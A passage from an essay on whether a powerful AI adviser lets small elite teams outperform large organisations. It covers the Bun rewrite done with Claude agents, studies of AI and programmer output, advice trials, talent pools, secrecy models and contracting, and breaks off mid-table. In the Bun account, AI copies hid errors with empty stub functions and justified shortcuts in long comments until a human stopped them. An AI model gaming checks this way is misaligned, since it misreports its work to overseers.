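In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic. He first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to write each pattern from the old code in the new language, and the model wrote up the answers as a guide. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, he ran about 50 automated workflows, some in sequence and some in parallel. In a typical workflow, one copy of the model wrote or repaired code, two others checked it for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. Up to 64 copies ran at once. The computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

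The first complete draft did not work. Once the team's tools could check it properly, they reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies of the model divided among themselves. The new version then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. These tests could be used unchanged because the team had written them in a different language from Bun itself. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and on 14 May every test passed.

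Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting them. Early on, copies of the model wiped out one another's unsaved work. Later, some removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify other shortcuts. Sumner then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. Someone who knew Bun less well might have accepted the shortcuts because they made the errors disappear.

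This AI edited files, ran tests and saved its own changes, rather than only giving advice. The port took 6,502 saved changes, or commits. A person pasting in an adviser's changes, one every two minutes for eight hours a day, would need 27 days, plus time to copy back the error messages. By this rough estimate, a pure adviser might have needed a month or two to do what the agent did in 11 days. That is still far less than a year, which suggests that the owner of an AI that only advises would lose surprisingly little in software.

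Readers have reason to discount the story somewhat, because Sumner works for the company that sells the model (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025) and nobody can test his estimate of a year. In a partial outside check, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found evidence that it ran on the new version of Bun. That supports Sumner's claim that the rewrite is in daily use, but it isn't much evidence about the rewrite's quality. Sumner lists 19 known bugs that the rewrite introduced, all since repaired, and 128 older bugs that it fixes.

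The job also suited the method unusually well. The old program defined what every part of the new one should do, and the tests could show whether it did. A team that writes a program from scratch has to decide what the program is for and write the tests too.

Even here, writing the code was only part of the work. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May but did not yet think it was ready for release. The team then put it through 11 rounds of security review and began feeding it random inputs around the clock to find bugs. Claude Code users received the new version from 17 June, and others could try a preview, but on 19 July the latest general release of Bun was still the old version. The rewrite therefore took 11 of at least 77 days between the start and a general release. Some of the remaining 66 days were surely spent waiting rather than working, but users who wanted the finished version still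 had to wait for it.

### From code to finished releases

A wider study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), found much the same thing among ordinary programmers. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about equally active in the same calendar week a year earlier. They used the previous year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

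The three kinds of tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and return finished changes. The table shows the level of each activity after a developer had adopted all three, as a multiple of the level before.

| Stage | Multiple of the earlier level |
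|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because only the figure for commits includes autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate the agents' effect on releases because agents cannot publish software themselves. Without the agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, which is still much more than the rise in releases.

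Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four large online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number rose from mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. Either the extra applications were poor or people take time to find new ones, but the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Keen developers may adopt AI just when they are about to work harder, although the researchers matched people on earlier activity to limit this bias.

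Their explanation is that each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. In their model, an hour of review can approve only so much AI-written code, and code that nobody has reviewed counts for nothing. How much this matters depends on whether extra code can stand in for review. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 1 or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of reviewers. When σ is below 1, the gain has a ceiling even if the code is free and unlimited:

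greatest possible gain = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ measures how heavily a stage depends on what the earlier stage supplies. If θ is 0.5, one per cent more code yields half a per cent more output. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. Unlimited code then raises the next stage's output by only 26 per cent if θ is 0.5, and slightly more than doubles it if θ is 0.9.

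Amdahl's law allows a larger gain, tenfold when 90 per cent of the time is thinking work. The two shares don't measure quite the same thing, but most of the difference between the predicted gains comes from what happens to the time saved. Under Amdahl's law, every saved hour goes into the remaining work, whereas Demirer and colleagues hold the effort at later stages fixed, a simplification they acknowledge. A small team in which everyone can review, test and release as well as write code should come closer to Amdahl's figure. In a large company where a separate department does the testing, faster programmers mainly lengthen that department's queue.

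This gives defenders of small teams a good argument, and Demirer makes part of it. According to Eastwood, he recommends that companies make their teams smaller, because smaller teams have fewer communication problems, and then move people to the stages that hold up the rest. His model also implies that an improvement near the end of a process raises final output more than an equal improvement at the start, because it passes through fewer stages. A sponsor with an excellent adviser might gain more by asking how to shorten the safety tests than by asking for a better design.

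Bun also fits the model. Tests and copies of the AI assigned to review the code did much of the checking that people would otherwise have done, so the code did not pile up waiting for human review.

### Does good advice need elite people?

The argument's defenders usually imagine an elite team, a small group selected for ability. Several trials bear on whether a team needs such people to benefit from good advice, which is a separate question from how fast they can work.

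The evidence most favourable to the first premise comes from the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 of the company's professionals worked on real product problems. They were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, either alone or in pairs that combined a commercial specialist with a technical one. Compared with people working alone without AI, judges scored the proposals of pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary), those of people working alone with AI 0.37 higher, and those of pairs with AI 0.39 higher. On average, AI therefore improved an individual's score more than a colleague did, and adding a colleague to someone who already had AI made almost no difference. Commercial and technical staff who used AI also produced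 proposals that covered both sides of the problem, whereas those without it leaned towards their own speciality.

In the trial, one person with an adviser could apparently do the planning work of two. But the participants were trained professionals who already knew the company's products, so the trial does not show that advice can replace competence. Their work also ended with a proposal, and nobody had to make the product.

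*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an older trial that measured financial results. From May to November 2023, the researchers gave half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access over WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and gave the other half a standard business guide. The owners worked in trades such as food, farming and car washing, and four in five had never used a generative AI tool, according to the researchers' later article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

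Otis and colleagues could not show that the adviser had any effect on revenue or profit on average. They found that owners who had been doing well before the trial did just over 15 per cent better with the adviser, while the others did about 8 per cent worse. If the two groups were equal in size, the average gain would be about 3.5 per cent, which is hard to detect among a few hundred small businesses whose takings vary from month to month.

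Both groups asked similar questions and received similar answers, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. In their later article, Otis and colleagues estimated the loss among weak performers at nearly 10 per cent and blamed generic or misleading advice that those owners lacked the judgement to filter out.

The trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably give fewer bad answers. Newer evidence of the same kind is scarce. Researchers in Kampala have registered a similar experiment, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, in which half the entrepreneurs get a customised AI adviser on marketing and products, but the registration contains the design but no results.

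The Kenyan result suggests that advice helps more capable people most. In the GitHub study, however, AI tools raised coding activity most among the less active developers, partly because someone who starts from a low level needs only a few extra commits to double their activity. Code also gives quick feedback. A bad suggestion usually fails when the programmer runs it, while a Kenyan shopkeeper who follows bad pricing advice may not learn that it was bad for months, if ever.

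A third trial, *Beyond Black Boxes*, compared two kinds of adviser, and its results are harder to interpret. In December 2024, management researchers paid 976 managers, recruited online, to write a plan for a start-up that would halve restaurant food waste in five years. Everyone first wrote a plan alone. One group then revised it alone, another revised it using an ordinary chat with GPT-4o, and a third used a simplified version of Aristotle, an adviser the researchers had built from the same model to coach people through a particular method of forming and testing business theories. Two experts scored every plan from one to five without knowing who had written it.

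The ordinary chat raised the experts' scores by about a quarter of a point more than working alone did. Aristotle, the purpose-built adviser, did not raise them on average. Yet its users raised their estimate of their own plan's chance of success by 3.3 percentage points more than people who worked alone, compared with 1.7 points more for users of the ordinary chat.

Among the 184 people with at least ten years' experience as managers, Aristotle raised the experts' scores by 0.42 points. Among the 113 with doctorates, it produced no clear improvement, although they raised their own estimates of success by 8.4 points. Almost two thirds of those with doctorates asked Aristotle a single question, while the experienced managers more often went back to refine their plans.

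The trial offers only weak evidence that experience helps people use advice or that education just makes them overconfident. The subgroups are small, the researchers tested many combinations, and the gain for experienced managers only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with doctorates also seem to have done well with the ordinary chat, so their education did not stop them from using advice. According to the abstract, experienced managers improved without becoming overconfident, but in the detailed results their confidence also rose by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, perhaps with good reason. Nobody started the companies, so we don't know whose plan would have worked.

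*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. The trial gave a series of biology tasks to 153 people with little laboratory experience. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models as well as the internet completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, and better ones have appeared since.

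Still, the result differs sharply from Procter & Gamble's. Both groups of AI users had access to good answers, but the professionals only had to write them down, while the novices had to carry them out by hand. Part of what the novices lacked was probably tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and struggle to put into words.

### Would better advice make ability matter less?

All these trials used advisers far weaker than the one the sponsor is supposed to have, so how the results change as advisers improve matters more than the results themselves. There are reasons to expect them to change in either direction.

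Better advice should reduce the need for people who can tell good advice from bad. The weak Kenyan performers lost money because they followed bad advice. If an adviser rarely gave bad advice and fitted its suggestions to each shop, an owner with little business sense could follow them and do well. A sponsor might then prefer diligent people to brilliant ones, who are much harder to find. This is the best argument that a sponsor with a superhuman adviser would not need an elite team.

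But it applies mainly to judgement. Once the adviser has taken over the thinking work, only doing work remains, so skill at it has a larger effect on the result. In the invented project with 144 days of doing work, a team that does it in a quarter less time saves 36 days. That is 15 per cent of the project's 240 days without an adviser, and 25 per cent of the 144 days that remain with a perfect one. A sponsor with perfect plans would therefore care more than before about having excellent welders and laboratory technicians, and less about having excellent strategists.

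A sponsor may also respond to better advice by attempting more difficult projects, as Lockheed did when it moved from the U-2 to the titanium A-12. An adviser may design a better engine that only a handful of machinists can make, unless the sponsor tells it to design for the workers available. A good adviser could do that, but the engine would usually perform somewhat worse.

Checking the adviser's work is the hardest part to predict. Sumner could catch his model's shortcuts because he knew Bun thoroughly. If no one on the team fully understands an adviser's work, even elite people cannot check it by reading it and have to rely on tests. That may not matter much when tests are easy to run and decisive, as with a port of existing software. But if the only test is the finished project, the team has to trust the adviser, almost regardless of how able its members are.

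Better advice probably makes elite planners less necessary and elite makers more valuable. No experiment has tested this directly. A direct test would need to vary the quality of both the advice and the people, and follow the work through to a finished product.

### Getting the team to believe the plan

A skilled team can still fail if its members doubt the plan. Eric Van den Steen, a Harvard economist, defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others. A company that has chosen its customers, for example, has also settled much about its prices and factories. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, extends Van den Steen's mathematical model to examine what would happen if an AI did the strategist's job.

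In the model, different people make the decisions in a project. The project gains value from each decision that is right in itself and from each pair of decisions that fit together. People may disagree about what is right even when they have the same information. Suppose one engineer chooses an aircraft's engine and another chooses its wing. Each right choice is worth 1, and an engine and wing that fit together are worth 3.

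- If both follow the adviser's plan, the project earns 5.
- If both ignore it and use an older, inferior design that they know well, the parts fit and the project earns 3.
- If one follows the plan and the other keeps to the old design, one choice is right, the parts do not fit, and the project earns 1.

A good plan that only half the team believes in can therefore do worse than a mediocre plan that everyone shares. The harm comes from decisions that don't fit together, so it is greatest in projects such as building an aircraft and smallest in jobs that people can do separately, such as picking fruit.

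A plan can work even if the people carrying it out don't believe in it. Gans finds that when a strategist has little credibility, formal control can take its place. For example, the chief engineer can order the second engineer to use the new wing. As trust in the strategist grows, control matters less. Van den Steen finds that strategies from a firm's leader work better than those from outsiders, because the leader controls the main decisions and everyone else can expect them to stand. A consultant's plan may be just as good, but the staff have reason to wonder whether anybody will stick to it.

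An oracle, like a consultant, controls nothing by design. It depends on the sponsor's authority, and its plan is only as credible as the sponsor's commitment to it. This becomes a problem when the adviser is very good, because it can produce an improved plan every week and the sponsor will be tempted to adopt each one. A change that shortens the remaining work by five days still delays the project if the team needs ten days to switch, and after several changes people will stop arranging their own work around the current plan. Ben Rich listed stable requirements as a condition of the Skunk Works method, and a sponsor with an oracle would have to ignore some good advice to keep them stable.

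Orders also have limits. A manager can see whether a team has used the new wing, but cannot easily see whether a technician who thinks a procedure is pointless has followed it carefully. Lockheed's titanium supplier had a contract from the start, but the contract was not enough until the supplier knew what the metal was for.

Gans's results come from a formal model, which he calls a thought experiment, and the model assumes that an AI is good at analysis and weak at winning people over. A superhuman adviser might be very persuasive, which would make this less of a problem. If it isn't, people's trust probably depends on whether they can check the advice. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on the subject, argues that organisations will hand strategic work to AI where they can most easily measure its performance, rather than where the reasoning is deepest.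 A store manager who sees the stock forecasts come true every week will soon follow them without argument, but a team that spends several years building one new aircraft has no such record until the end.

Small teams have an advantage here, because a sponsor can explain a plan to twelve people in an afternoon and answer their objections, whereas a company of ten thousand hears it third-hand. But an elite team will probably have more objections. The strong performers in Kenya gained because they took some of the adviser's suggestions and rejected others. With a much better adviser, the sponsor would often want such people to follow its advice, but could not easily tell when they were right to reject it.

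## How many elite teams one sponsor can have

A team small enough to hear a plan in an afternoon can usually do only one job at a time. A sponsor who wants a new aircraft, a new vaccine and a new payments system needs at least three teams, and a more ambitious sponsor might want fifty. The obvious solution is to add more small teams instead of enlarging one. Each team keeps its short lines of communication, and one AI adviser can serve them all, because running many copies of an AI is much easier than finding more people.

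But every new team draws on the same supply of talent, adds to the number of people who know what the sponsor is doing, and takes up some of the sponsor's time.

### Talent

Suppose 4,000 engineers have the right training for a job and the sponsor wants teams of 20. One team takes the best 0.5 per cent of them, ten teams take the best 5 per cent, and a hundred teams take the better half. If ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

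average ability of the top share q = φ(z) ÷ q

Here z is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the mean, that a share q of people exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For the top 5 per cent, z is 1.645 and φ(z) is 0.103, so φ(z) ÷ q is 0.103 ÷ 0.05, or about 2.1.

| Teams of 20 | Share of the pool | Average ability (standard deviations above the mean) | Output per person, bell curve | Output per person, 80/20 pattern |
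|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.9 | 1.9 times average | 96 times average |
| 10 | 5% | 2.1 | 1.6 times average | 13 times average |
| 100 | 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 times average | 1.8 times average |

If one standard deviation of ability is worth 30 per cent of an average person's output, as the fourth column assumes, going from one team to ten lowers output per person by only about 13 per cent. The average across a hundred teams is still respectable, but if the sponsor fills them in order of ability, the people in the hundredth are barely better than the typical engineer in the pool.

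These averages are optimistic because they assume that the sponsor can measure ability exactly and that everyone accepts its offer. If its selection test correlates at 0.5 with real ability, which would be good for ordinary hiring, the averages in the third column halve, and the first team averages only about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the test is perfect but only one engineer in five is willing to join, the pool shrinks to 800. The first team then averages 2.3, ten teams average 1.3, and the sponsor cannot fill a hundred teams.

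Ability may also be more skewed than a bell curve. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that performance fitted a power law better than a bell curve. In a power law, a few people account for a very large share of the total. Their first study counted the articles that 490,185 researchers had published in the five leading journals of their fields over nine and a half years, and the power law fitted better in all 54 fields.

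The last column of the table shows an extreme case, the 80/20 pattern, where the top fifth of people produce 80 per cent of the output. People in the top fraction q then produce, on average, about q^(−0.861) times as much as the average person. The first team of 20 would produce 48 per cent of what all 4,000 engineers could, and the next nine teams together would add only 18 per cent. Those nine would still produce, on average, four times as much as an average team, so they might well be worth having, but the sponsor would be wrong to expect ten teams to produce ten times as much as the first.

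Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme skew may come from the way O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before researchers can use it to infer how job performance is distributed. The journal study, for example, left out every researcher who had never published in the chosen journals. That could produce a skewed result even if performance follows a bell curve, because the top slice of a bell curve is lopsided.

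The right curve probably depends on the work. A brilliant algorithm can be worth more than a hundred ordinary ones because anyone can copy it for free, but no welder works 96 times as fast as the average welder. If the adviser takes over most of the thinking work, the skills a sponsor still needs are mostly like welding, and the bell curve fits them better. That strengthens the argument for many teams, since the tenth team of welders would be nearly as good as the first.

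The sponsor could also try to enlarge the pool by training people, as the US military has long done with special operations forces such as the Army Rangers and the Navy SEALs. John Collins, a retired Army colonel, wrote five maxims about these forces, in 1987 by his own account (Collins 2008, *U.S. Special Operations*), and the command that runs them, USSOCOM, still publishes them. Two of the maxims are that quality is better than quantity and that such forces cannot be mass-produced, because units take years to reach the necessary proficiency (USSOCOM, *SOF Truths*). Another is that competent forces cannot be created after an emergency has begun (Caruso, *SOF Truths...Relationships truly matter*).

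These are an organisation's beliefs about itself, and elite organisations have an interest in being hard to copy. Still, people inside them have described the strain when demand exceeds what training can supply. In Hurlburt Field's *SOF truths set Air Commandos apart*, a sergeant at the Florida air base recalled training for ten years before his first combat mission, at the start of the war in Afghanistan. He said the Air Force was now sending people into battle three weeks after they finished training. He did not say how long the newcomers had trained, so the comparison is loose.

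A superhuman adviser might shorten training by tutoring each recruit, though the novices who used AI in a biology laboratory gained little from good answers when they lacked the manual skill to carry them out. Collins's fifth maxim is that most special operations need help from ordinary forces. The U-2 team likewise needed the Air Force's engines, pilots and weather forecasts, and fifty such teams would need fifty times as much help from the institutions they were supposed to avoid.

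### Meta buys a team

Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to overcome the shortage of talent with money. R&D World reported that in June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became its head of AI. That summer Meta hired more than 50 researchers from competitors with multimillion-dollar pay packages, according to Silberling (2025), *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs amid ongoing reorganization*. Many of the best-paid recruits joined TBD Lab, a unit of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs division. Some packages there were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta cuts 600 jobs at AI Superintelligence Labs* (2025), which summarises a New York Times report.

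Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed that none of his company's best people had accepted. He had an obvious motive to say so, but the claim illustrates the shrinking pool, because even a sponsor with enormous sums to spend can choose only from people who are willing to move.

In a memo on 22 October 2025, Wang told staff that he was cutting about 600 jobs from a division of about 3,000. None of the cuts were in TBD Lab. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) quotes him as writing that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Going from 3,000 people to 2,400 cuts the staff by 20 per cent and the number of possible pairs by 36 per cent, from about 4.5 million to 2.9 million. Most of those pairs never spoke to each other, so the real saving in conversations was probably smaller.

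The division released its first large model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 after spending nine months rebuilding Meta's methods. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher, whereas Meta's best model of April 2025 had scored 18. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56, second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Meta had gone from far behind to nearly level with the leader in about 16 months.

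That is good evidence that a determined sponsor can hire one excellent team and get results quickly, but it doesn't show that the team escaped the large institution. Meta had promised $72 billion of AI investment for 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and trained the October models in a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. In its own announcement, Meta credited "teams across Meta". In May 2026 it cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, partly to offset its spending on infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the star recruits rather than the computers.

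Meta also hired its team from rivals, which did not add to the total supply of talent. It put many of its expensive recruits into one lab and protected that lab while cutting others. A sponsor who wanted ten labs of the same quality would have had to find about 500 such researchers, and other companies would have raised pay to keep them.

### Secrecy

Each additional team adds a risk of exposure for sponsors whose plans fail once rivals or the authorities respond. Other sponsors, such as a company developing a vaccine, may be happy for everyone to know about their work.

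Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to estimate that risk. He wanted to show that very large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have come to light long ago. In his model, N people keep a secret for t years, and each has a small chance r of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − r)^N))

The chance that all N people keep quiet for a year is (1 − r)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Grimes treats this last probability as a constant yearly rate of leaks and multiplies it by t to get the expected number of leaks over the whole period. If leaks occur randomly at a constant rate, the chance of none is exp(−expected number), so the chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−expected number).

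The table shows the result after ten years for teams of 20. Its columns use the lowest and highest values of r that Grimes estimated from three real scandals.

| Teams | People | r = 4 in a million | r = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.08% | 5% |
| 10 | 200 | 0.8% | 38% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 32% | over 99.9% |

At the low rate, a sponsor could run fifty secret teams for a decade with little risk of exposure. Grimes calculated that up to 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. At the high rate, even ten teams would be risky. The choice of r therefore matters more than anything else in the model, and it is also the model's weakest part.

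Grimes assumed that each of the three secrets he studied had reached an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The lowest figure came from PRISM, an internet surveillance programme that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret for about six years until Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same figure. Misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory gave one 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest figure in his calculations because he wanted his assumptions to favour the conspirators.

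Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, gives reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. They may be too high because all three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did. Grimes also dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when he judged that the study had become unethical, although officials had deceived the men since 1932. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers that estimate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. But the estimates may be too low because Grimes divided the risk among each institution's entire staff, including 30,000 people at the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew about it, r would be about 409 in a million, a hundred times his figure.

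The last objection is the most important one for an elite team, because everyone on a team of 20 normally knows what the team is doing. So the higher rates in the table are probably a better guide than the rate Grimes preferred, unless his reliance on exposed secrets distorted the estimates more than this problem did.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is fatal. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, revealed in 2006 that his employer was helping the NSA collect data, and little happened until Snowden produced documents seven years later. However, a sponsor's rivals might act on a rumour, without the evidence a newspaper needs before it prints an accusation.

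The model also assumes that one person's leak has no bearing on anyone else's. But a scandal or a bad manager can turn a whole team against the sponsor at once, while a loyal team may watch its members closely. If leaks cluster in this way and the average leak rate stays the same, the chance of any exposure falls, because several leaks may come from the same project and one is enough to expose it. Suppose half of all projects with 10,000 people have no leakers and the other half have a leak rate of 8 in a million instead of 4. The average chance of exposure over ten years is then 27 per cent instead of 32. People who share an objection may also refuse orders together, which the formula leaves out because it counts only leaks.

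On the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, also pointed out an error in Grimes's calculations for shrinking groups. In these calculations, the chance that a secret has already come out goes down over time, which is impossible. The error does not affect the results for groups of constant size. A later version of the model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, handles changing group sizes correctly but still treats leaks as independent.

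Turnover increases the risk of exposure because people who leave a team still know its secret. If a team of 20 replaces five members a year, 70 people know the secret after ten years. A sponsor can reduce this risk by finishing quickly, as Lockheed did with the U-2. At the higher leak rate, fifty teams have an 89 per cent chance of exposure over ten years, but about 20 per cent over one year.

Telling each team only its own part of the secret limits the damage from any one leak, but it also creates the trouble Lockheed had with its titanium supplier, who did not know why the metal mattered. With fifty teams, somebody, usually the sponsor, has to know how the parts fit together.

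### The sponsor's attention

An exempt team needs someone powerful enough to defend its exemption, as President Eisenhower did for the U-2. A president can do that for one aircraft, and perhaps for five, but not for fifty without neglecting the rest of his job.

Suppose the sponsor can spare 30 hours a week and each team needs three hours, two for reading reports and studying problems and one for meetings and disputes. The sponsor can then oversee ten teams. With fifty, each would get 36 minutes a week. Sponsors usually respond by appointing deputies, but deputies have less authority than the sponsor, and teams under different deputies will compete for the same people and equipment. Fifty teams also form 1,225 pairs, so if one pair in twenty has a conflict in a given year, someone has to settle about 60 conflicts. A sponsor who adds enough deputies, meetings and rules to manage this has built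 another large institution.

Exemptions also lose value as more teams get them, because part of their value is a place at the front of the queue. Suppose a test facility handles one job a week. A single team with priority waits only for the current job to finish. If fifty teams with equal priority submit jobs together, they wait an average of 24.5 weeks, longer than the twenty weeks that ten successive reviews took in the earlier example. Something like this happened at Meta before the October cuts, when research and product teams in its AI unit competed for computing resources, according to CNBC's sources, as cited by R&D World. Even a single elite team may have to wait, as the U-2 team did for the engine it wanted.

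If a form serves no purpose, fifty teams can skip it as easily as one, and the sensible course is to abolish it for everybody. But most checks catch something occasionally. If each unchecked team has a 2 per cent chance a year of a serious accident or fraud, one team will probably run for decades without trouble, while fifty teams have a 64 per cent chance each year of at least one such incident. After the first, the sponsor will find it hard to defend the exemptions of the other 49.

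A superhuman adviser could relieve some of this pressure. It could read every team's reports, compare spending with forecasts, notice when two teams were solving the same problem, and tell the sponsor which three of the fifty teams needed attention that week. In the example above, perfect help with reading and analysis would remove two of the three hours per team, so the sponsor could look after thirty teams instead of ten. The hour of meetings and disputes would remain, so Amdahl's law applies to the sponsor as well as to the project.

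To do this reviewing, the adviser would need to know about test results, design changes, staff departures, and private complaints as well as budgets and schedules, because a team can be on budget and still be in trouble. It would also need to know what the sponsor wants when aims conflict, such as how much delay to accept for a safer aircraft. Sponsors often discover such preferences only when a case forces them to choose.

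Johnson's rule about recording important work thoroughly would help, because an adviser could read those records without demanding extra paperwork. But the adviser would see only the faults the team had written down, and Johnson himself had to visit the test site to sort out the A-12's wiring. Teams would also learn what the adviser looked for and have an incentive to supply it, especially if its assessment decided their funding. Sumner caught his AI agents' shortcuts because he knew the code himself.

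Secrecy makes the reviewing harder still. Keeping teams apart protects the sponsor only while nobody has access to every team's work, but an adviser that reviews fifty teams needs that access. Anyone who got into its records would learn more than they could from fifty separate leaks. The sponsor can restrict what the adviser sees, but its reviews will be worse.

The adviser can help least with disputes. It may be right to recommend that team 12 get the test facility before team 31, but the head of team 31 will give way only if people believe the sponsor will back the recommendation. The sponsor has to overrule people often enough to maintain that belief. Announcing that the adviser's rulings are final would save the sponsor a great deal of time, but the system would then be running the organisation rather than advising it.

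## Hiring contractors instead of building an organisation

Contracting out means paying an independent organisation to do a job instead of employing people and directing their work. The CIA did this when it hired Lockheed, which already employed Kelly Johnson and his engineers and remained responsible for paying, housing and managing them. A sponsor who cannot look after fifty teams might hire fifty contractors in the same way. This appeals to a sponsor with a superhuman adviser, because the adviser can supply the design and the contractor already has the workshops, licences and trained staff that the sponsor would need years to assemble.

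### When buying beats employing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist, since an entrepreneur could in principle employ nobody and buy each task from the cheapest supplier. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because the buyer has to find suppliers, agree on a price, and write and enforce a contract. A company hires staff when directing them costs less than negotiating each task. It stops growing when organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying it.

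Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, worked out when an organisation should buy a service instead of doing the work itself. Buying tends to work better when the buyer can specify the result and check it, when several suppliers compete, and when neither side has to invest in assets that are useful only to the other. Office cleaning meets all three conditions, because anyone can see whether a floor is clean, most cities have dozens of cleaning firms, and the same equipment works in any building.

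The condition about assets is the least obvious. Suppose a supplier spends $10 million on tooling for the sponsor's machine, and could resell the tooling for only $1 million. Before buying it, the supplier can insist on a price that covers the whole cost. Afterwards the sponsor can demand a discount, and the supplier will accept almost any deal that leaves it more than $1 million above its running costs. Economists call this hold-up, and suppliers can do it too. A sponsor who has worked with one supplier for two years would lose that time by switching, so the supplier can raise its price. Williamson pointed out that a contract may begin with many bidders but often ends with a buyer and a seller who would both lose too much by leaving. A detailed contract helps, but it cannot cover every surprise.

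Unusual projects have the most surprises. When Lockheed took on the A-12, nobody could have specified how to weld its titanium panels, because nobody knew that the town's water supply would affect the welds. Only one company was developing the engine, so the CIA could not turn to a competitor when the work ran late and over budget. Secrecy also removes competition, because a sponsor who invites bids has to tell the bidders something about the project. If ten companies each show the specification to 20 people, 200 people know the secret, and most of them work for companies that did not get the job.

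Critics of the workaround argument also object more generally that many contractors are themselves large organisations, with their own budget rounds, reviews and lawyers. A sponsor who hires one takes on its bureaucracy along with its workers, and usually cannot see inside it. Whether the sponsor gains therefore depends on the bureaucracy of the contractor it hires. NASA has tested this twice.

### What NASA saved on cargo flights

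NASA traditionally bought rockets on cost-plus contracts, which pay a contractor's costs plus a fee, so the government bears any overrun. In 2006, with the Space Shuttle due to retire, it instead offered companies fixed sums towards developing their own spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. SpaceX told the House Science Committee that NASA paid only after a company had met technical and financial milestones. According to Zapata, in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, NASA paid SpaceX $396 million and the company invested $454 million of its own. NASA bought deliveries from SpaceX but did not own the rocket.

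SpaceX developed that rocket, the Falcon 9, for about $300 million, after spending about $90 million on a smaller one, the Falcon 1. NASA verified both figures. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) uses a computer model that the agency shares with the Air Force to estimate, in 2010 dollars, what the Falcon 9 would have cost by other methods.

| Estimate | Millions of dollars |
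|---|---|
| First estimate, NASA's traditional approach | 3,977 |
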